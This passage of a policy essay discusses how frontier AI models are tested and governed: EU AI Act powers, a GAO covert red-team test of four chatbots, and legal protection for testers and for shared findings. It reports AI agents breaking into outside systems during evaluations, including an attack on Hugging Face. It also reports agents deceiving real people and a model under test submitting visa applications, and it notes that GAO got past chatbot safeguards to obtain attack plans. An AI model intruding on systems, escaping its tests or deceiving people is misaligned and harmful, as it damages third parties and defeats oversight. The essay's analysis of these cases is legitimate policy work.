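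Embedded evaluators would see things that a tester with only a finished model cannot. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Anthropic overlooked its January intrusion for at least six months. An embedded evaluator with access to the records might have found either problem sooner.

Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Those supervisors work for an authority that can punish the bank, but METR has no such power, and Anthropic can end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary. His other precedent is the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft, which shows that a legal power to test does not guarantee independence. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and one of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019.

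David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He thinks the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a related objection to the September essay. Anthropic was then ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public, and Karpf thinks a company in that position should not be trusted with so much say over the industry's pace.

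Testing costs would weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that brings in $20 billion and 20% from one that brings in $100 million. A law could avoid most of this disparity by covering only the most capable models, since any company that can afford to train one can probably afford to have it tested. The waiting period would also affect the leading company first, because it is the most likely to have a much stronger model.

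Established companies would gain more from controlling the details. They could press for thresholds that catch a new competitor, or for assessors who already know their products. This is a good reason to keep developers from choosing the assessors or setting the thresholds, but a weak argument against outside testing itself. Keeping the present system also favours large companies, which already have the contacts in Washington to negotiate a release.

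Any such law would also need people to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a rival framework from OpenAI gave far more detail on overriding other laws than on measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Most of what the framework needed did not yet exist. Amodei's plan depends on the same missing institutions. Without enough qualified testers, a testing requirement would lead to long queues or superficial tests.

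### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has legal powers of the kind Amodei wants. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The EU's AI Act, which grants these powers, also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. The Commission can also fine a company that refuses to provide access, so European testers depend less on companies' voluntary cooperation than CAISI or AISI do.

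The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission issues guidance on the Act and enforces it, so it combines roles much as the NSA does. But the law is public, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, whereas nobody can enforce Executive Order 14409 in an American court.

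The Commission's powers may soon be seriously tested for the first time. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after agents from both companies had got into outside systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption is meant to let companies and universities experiment without following rules written for products. On this reading, the Commission has no authority over an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test, however much damage it does.

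There are several replies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the Act seems to mean planned trials outside a laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that description. The exemption is also weaker for any model that was already on sale when the test took place. The best reply is that the Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A company could answer that the duty begins only once a model is on the market, and the courts may have to decide.

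If the lawyers are right, the Commission could examine a model after its release but would have no authority over the stage at which the worst incidents of 2026 happened. It also has no general right to test a model before release, something CAISI and AISI regularly do by agreement.

### A covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots without asking their developers for access. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026) describes the test, which covered Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used services at the time.

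GAO chose two scenarios with the help of experts. In one, the tester asked for help with a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and in the other, with an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and identified them by letter instead of name in the results.

Each of the four produced detailed plans in less than 12 hours. At some point each also refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO got round these safeguards with common techniques. It then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable, but did not carry any of them out.

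The developers could not prepare a special version of the product or negotiate over the findings, so GAO tested the same safeguards the public encounters. CBEST keeps its tests secret from a bank's security staff for a similar reason. GAO's results are strong evidence that the safeguards on all four services could fail against a determined person with no special access. Because the testers did trigger the safeguards, the results also show that an early refusal is poor evidence that a model will keep refusing.

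The test cannot rank the chatbots because each faced only one scenario, so a difference between two of them might come from the subject of the scenario. Customers also could not tell which product did better, because the chatbots are identified only by letter. A single success does not show how often an attempt would work. Measuring how much the chatbots add to the danger would require comparing their users with people who had only a search engine. The developers have also released newer models since the spring.

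A covert tester also sees only what the product shows. AISI and CAISI could find weak points quickly because Anthropic let them see its classifiers' scores. Cooperative testing is better for fixing problems, while GAO's method is better for checking whether a developer's claims hold up in practice. GAO cannot order companies to make repairs, but officials from the four companies generally told it that they would continue to improve safety.

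### Legal protection for testers

A private researcher who copied GAO's test would take more risk. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, and the researcher could lose an account needed for other work. Testing that reaches a company's systems can also raise questions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that law, but this policy is easier to withdraw than a law and does not prevent companies from suing.

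*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. However, a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. Registering researchers in advance would help to tell them apart, but if they registered with the developer, the test would no longer be covert. They could instead register with a university or a public body, which would confirm their status only if the developer took action against them.

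The protection should also have limits. A rule that excused testers for any harm done in good faith would be hard to defend after AISI's agents tried to deceive real people in July. A reasonable rule would require testers to contain their agents, stay within agreed targets, keep dangerous findings private and report them promptly.

### Protection for shared findings

Companies that share what they learn need a different kind of protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, an American law that expires on 11 December, shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats in the way it prescribes. It also exempts that information from freedom of information requests and generally bars regulators from using it to take action against those companies' lawful activities.

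The act lapsed once, for six weeks in autumn 2025. Even a permanent renewal would leave gaps, because Congress wrote the act before frontier models existed. It covers weaknesses in software and ways of defeating security controls, so it might protect a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards. It probably would not protect a finding that a model had become much better at hacking, or that an agent had deceived people during a test. Congress could settle this by adding findings from AI tests to the act's definitions.

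Without such protection, candour can harm a company. California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses the company's own disclosures against it. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October Trump's AI task force took its first action, prompted by a case in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Officials had good reason to act, but other companies will have noticed that such a case can lead to government action once it becomes known. British banks face a similar risk when they speak in the Bank of England's forum on frontier AI.

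Under a well-tested compromise in aviation, American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons and has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator does not use the reports against the pilots who file them, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations that they report promptly. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes. Under a similar scheme for AI, a developer could safely report a test environment that someone had wrongly connected to the internet, while an attack like the one on Hugging Face would still go to the authorities. The body receiving the reports would need to be separate from any regulator, and CAISI would be a less convincing choice if its senior staff answered to the White House.
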